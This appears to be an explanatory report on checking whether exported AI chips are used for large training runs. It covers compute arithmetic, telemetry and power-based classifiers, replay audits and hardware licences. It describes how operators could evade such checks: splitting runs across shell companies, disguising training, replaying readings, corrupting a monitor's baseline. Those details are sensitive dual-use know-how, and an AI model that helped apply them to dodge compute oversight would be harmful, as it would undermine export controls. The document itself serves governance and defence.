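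The government issued the rule without first asking for public comments, which can prevent companies from rushing orders through before a restriction begins. However, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that the rule was coming, at a time when Commerce was under criticism for the delay. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and the rule applies in the meantime. Morrison Foerster suggests that they focus their comments on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked sites.

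## Checking what AI chips are used to train

The November rule's threshold, about 760 H100s, is based on how many chips a Chinese customer can use, not on what the customer does with them. To judge a training run, an inspector would need to know how much computation it took, which chips it used, how long they ran and who the developer was. The inspector would also need to know whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one to answer requests. Contracts and company registers may identify the developer. The rest of the information has to come from the chips, their power supply or the developer's own records.

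### The arithmetic of a training run

The total computation in a run is

operations = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips in a training run never reach their datasheet speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Forty percent of peak is a good result. In tests by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, ordinary training software reached about 40 percent on eight H100s and 27 percent on 48. At 40 percent, 760 H100s running for 90 days perform

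760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about seven times the figure for GPT-3 and close to the 2.6 × 10²⁴ that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives for PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. It is far below 10²⁶, the threshold in a US executive order that, from October 2023 until January 2025, required developers to report training runs above that level. The 760 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s.

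A limit on total computation works only if someone adds up all the parts of a run. The table shows what separate observers would see if a developer split a run of 10²⁶ operations among them.

| Division of the run | What each observer sees |
|---|---|
| Two data centres | 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Four shorter runs, each continuing from the last | 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| 43 customer accounts | About 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations on 756 chips, just under the November rule's threshold |

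Splitting a training run between buildings slows it down, because the chips have to exchange data over longer and slower links, but splitting it into stages run at different times adds almost no delay. Shavit proposes making every run start from random numbers generated from a short, known seed, so that a developer could not pass off a half-trained model as the start of a new run. Buyers can also divide a purchase among companies. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* criticised an exception in the January 2025 rules that let each firm in many countries receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Twenty shell companies could have acquired enough chips for the 90-day run, and Burga noted that a shell company costs as little as a few thousand dollars.

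Cloud companies could share information to find a training run split among them, but each would first have to recognise training on its own chips. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether companies could recognise it.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), the chips work out how to change each of the model's internal numbers to improve those predictions (the backward pass), and then they make the changes (the update). Running a trained model for users, called serving, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running only the forward pass on it.

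Nvidia's chips already report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs included training, serving, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

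At that false-alarm rate, a classifier that judged each half-minute period separately would raise about 88 false alarms a day on a chip that did no training, since a day has 2,880 such periods. An inspector would have to ignore brief alarms and look for long ones. Even then, some other kinds of work might look like training all day.

The two researchers also tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training in 20 general ways, such as mixing it with serving or making it imitate other work, and retrained the classifier after each round. It caught every disguise it had already seen. Against the hardest new ones, designed with knowledge of an earlier version, it caught between 43 and 87 percent. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several GPUs. This is encouraging because large training runs need many GPUs, although the largest machine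 in the tests had only eight.

All these results depend on genuine readings, but the operator controls the software that reports them. To hide training, an operator could replay old readings from a chip that was serving customers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for hardware that protects the readings inside the chip, signs those sent to the inspector, and prevents anyone from replacing the classifier.

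### Measuring power from outside

An inspector could avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring a chip's electric current directly. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made five-second recordings at ten million readings a second. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen.

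The update was the main sign of training, because it causes a brief, deep dip in power. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. For three of the disguises, it caught at least 99 percent of the recordings. The fourth disguise changed only a small part of the model and hid the changes among long stretches of serving. The classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of those recordings, and adding a test for the dip raised that to at least 98 percent.

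Both of these classifiers needed examples of training. The method in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead checks whether a chip is doing anything other than its declared work. The inspector first records the chip's current while the chip does everything the operator has declared, including sitting idle. A program learns the patterns in those recordings and raises an alarm when later readings differ. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

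Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time. Less than half an hour was declared serving, which produced no alarms, but that result is statistically compatible with as many as six an hour. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million parameters.

A more worrying weakness is that the operator could corrupt the initial recordings. If the inspector forgets to record some legitimate work, the monitor usually sounds almost constantly, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator manages to train a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and stay silent. In one test, adding only 18 five-second samples of training to 340 honest ones hid one form of training completely. Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording session and later test the monitor by running training of their own. They would need to include less obvious forms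 of training, because the spoiled monitor still caught the obvious ones.

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive in a data centre with 30,000 chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the use of a single meter for the whole facility. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. This rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone.

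In simulations, this method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. One of the eight disguises worked well, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods. But a run lasts for weeks, so the inspector can combine evidence from many periods. After a day, the method had caught 87 percent of runs using that disguise, with false alarms on about one in a thousand days of honest use. In a small experiment, the disguise also required 93 percent more computing to produce an equally good model.

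These are good odds for an inspector, but the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre and had to build their own model of how serving uses power. Some legitimate work also draws power in a regular pattern, so servers that process large batches of documents overnight could trigger a false alarm, as could some equipment unrelated to AI.

A network tap could observe the exchanges between chips more directly. Kimpson and colleagues mention taps as an option, but object that the inspector would have to trust hardware the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned to recognise signs of this traffic in the chips' own readings. Neither experiment tested a separate tap, so neither shows how often one would raise false alarms.

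### How much work power readings can hide

Recognising training is easier than measuring how much of it took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

energy used = energy per operation × operations + overhead

An energy meter measures only the total energy used. The energy per operation depends on the length of the numbers in bits, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator can change. An operator could therefore run the declared work more efficiently than the inspector expects and use the saved energy for other work.

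The researchers calculated from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 that a perfect power meter could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. That worst case may not be achievable in practice, but they found a schedule that would hide at least 41 percent. The worst-case figure fell to 5.9 percent when they assumed other restrictions and that the inspector could re-run the declared work under known conditions.

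For 760 H100s running for 90 days, 41 percent of capacity is about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as the whole training run calculated earlier. At 5.9 percent, the operator could still hide about as much computation as it took to train GPT-3. The exact figures would differ on an H100, but a power bill is poor evidence that a data centre stayed below a computing limit. The calculation also assumes that the declared work happened, which an inspector would have to check in some other way.

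### Re-running samples of declared training

Shavit's 2023 proposal combined records inside the chip with spot checks of the developer's account:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in its memory and saves a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the copy changes.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model.
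3. Inspectors choose chips at random, match their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and collect the fingerprints.
4. The developer produces a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint.
5. Inspectors re-run a few segments to see whether the transcript is genuine, then check whether the run broke any rules.

The inspectors do not have to visit many chips to catch a very large run. A year-long run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If their owner has 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has roughly a 3.8 percent chance of holding a relevant fingerprint. With 60 inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one is

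1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 90 percent

For a run the size of GPT-3, the same owner would have to submit to about 24,300 inspections a year. Shavit's calculation also covers only runs that reach twice the permitted computation. A fingerprint from before the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped training at that point.

The hardest step in 2023 was re-running the training. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Two chips may add in different orders, and over thousands of steps the small differences add up to different models. An inspector who accepts approximate matches may also accept a forged transcript, and researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier scheme of that kind.

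Since then, engineers have made exact matches possible by fixing the order of every calculation. *Verde* (2025) describes a system for settling disputes between companies that claim different results for the same training. The system narrows the disagreement to one training step, then to a single calculation that a referee can check. Its exact arithmetic increased a small model's running time on an A100 by about 60 percent.

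Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, then trained an entire model, OPEN-1B, this way. Training took 28 days on 48 H100s, and anyone can replay any of the 80,957 steps on a single machine and check whether the result matches exactly. It took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary software, a slowdown that would stretch a 90-day run to well over a year on the same chips. The reported training speed implies a total of about 4.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a five-hundredth of the 760-chip run.

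Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, is cheaper to check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, had the company doing the work seal its records before learning which steps the auditor would choose. In separate tests, they re-ran 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion internal numbers and matched every one exactly. If an auditor picks *s* steps at random from *N*, of which *k* are false, the chance of picking at least one false step is

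chance = 1 − (ways to choose *s* from *N* − *k*) ÷ (ways to choose *s* from *N*)

An auditor who checks 10 steps out of 200 has a 5 percent chance of finding at least one false step if there is only one, a 41 percent chance if there are 10, and a 66 percent chance if there are 20. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a developer who invented a large part of the record than one who added a few poisoned examples. Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual readings. This cut audit time by about half or two-thirds for some kinds of cheating, but increased it by 38 percent for another kind that left the readings looking normal.

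*OVIG* (2026) casts more doubt on using exact re-runs in ordinary training, where developers choose fast software over repeatable results. It also says that cryptographic proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

A perfect re-run can confirm the work that the developer declared, but it cannot show that the chips did nothing else that month. Shavit's random fingerprints were meant to rule out undeclared work, but they depend on chips with tamper-resistant logging. A continuous power monitor like Kimpson's could help, because it checks for work missing from the declaration.

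### Keeping models and data secret

A transcript that lets an inspector repeat a training run would also let a competitor copy it. Gensyn avoided the problem by publishing everything, and Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor is allowed to see the model and the training data. A leading AI company is unlikely to accept either arrangement, especially if the inspector works for a foreign government.

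Shavit suggested re-running the segments on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would first hand over only fingerprints of the transcript and bring the data into the cluster later. The inspectors would learn whether the check had succeeded without seeing the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar facility, but warns that this information could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Building a cluster that two rival governments both trust may be harder than re-running the training.

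Power readings and usage counters reveal much less, since they contain no training data, but they still carry some risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its internal numbers. A probe precise enough to recognise training might therefore be useful to a spy, and operators would want a say in who keeps the recordings and for how long.

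### Metering and operating licences

A chip could also meter its own use. Secure circuits inside it would count its operations and sign the total, and an inspector would collect the totals from all the chips in a data centre. This would avoid the guesswork in measuring power. But a count of operations alone would not show whether 32,500 chips worked on one large model or on thousands of small jobs, or whether they were training or serving.

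*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more ambitious device: tamper-proof hardware that would record how much computation and data a training run used, the model's size and which safety tests the developer carried out. It could then confirm that the run met a set of rules without revealing the details. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the broader design as still at an early stage.

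An operating licence would also limit what the chip can do. The chip would need a signed permission, valid for a set period or amount of work, and would slow down or stop when the permission ran out. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if the owner had moved the chip or broken the terms. In an "offline" version, the owner would load each new permission by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection. Burga also suggests selling chips in fixed sets, or restricting how fast they can exchange data with chips outside their set, to make them less useful for large training runs.

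Burga expected some of these features to need years of research before they were secure, and thought none of them safe enough to justify selling restricted chips to China or Russia. A government with physical possession of the chips could spend heavily on defeating the protection. Honest owners would worry that a lost key or a political dispute could shut down a working data centre. Nvidia's objection to kill switches, and the Chip Security Act's clause on them, seem to apply to such licences too.

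### What works now

Inspectors could use some methods today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that exporters compare a buyer's stated purpose with public records of its business. A property company that orders 1,000 GPUs for "research" should have to explain why it needs them. This check is cheap, but it happens before the chips are used, so it can't show what they are later used to train.

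An inspector at the site could count the chips, see how they are wired together, interview the staff and compare the operator's job logs with its electricity bills. To escape detection, a false log would have to be consistent with all of this evidence. But, as with the computer inspections of the late 1990s, an inspector cannot tell what the machines were used for earlier by looking at them.

| Method | State of development in late 2026 |
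|---|---|
| Checks of public records, job logs and sites | Usable now; they depend heavily on honest records |
| Classifying work from the chip's own readings | Tested on nine GPU models; the readings are available now, but the operator can falsify them |
| Current probe on a chip | Laboratory prototype, tested on single GPUs |
| Power meter on a data centre | Tested in simulation |
| Network taps | Proposed |
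| Exact re-running of training | Works for small models and for fine-tuning mid-sized ones |
| Random fingerprints saved by the chip | Proposed in 2023 |
| Metering and operating licences | Proposed; some features need years of development |

None of these methods can detect training in a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Shavit wanted governments to record every advanced chip as it left the factory and keep a directory of owners, but acknowledged that hundreds of thousands had already been sold. Smuggling has increased the number of unrecorded chips. If the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips were all H100s working together at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a week. They are surely scattered among many owners, but a few large groups would be enough for a serious training run.

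### Computation outside classic training

Most of these proposals assume that a model gets its abilities from one long training run. Developers now also improve models by letting them work longer on each answer, which happens during serving rather than training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and serving may no longer be a reliable basis for rules, and that the two may become harder to distinguish by the readings they produce.

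Reinforcement learning already makes it harder to distinguish training a model from serving it to users. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts can take much of the computing, and on a chip it looks like serving. A developer could generate the attempts in one data centre and update the model in another. A classifier at the first site might then correctly detect no training, even though much of the computing used to improve the model took place there.

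A limit on total computation, whatever its purpose, would avoid this problem but would also restrict a popular chatbot that was only answering its users. Kimpson's approach of comparing work with a declaration is more flexible because no one has to decide what counts as training, but the declaration has to be specific enough. If an operator declares only that its chips will generate text, their work would still match the declaration even if another company used that text to train a model.
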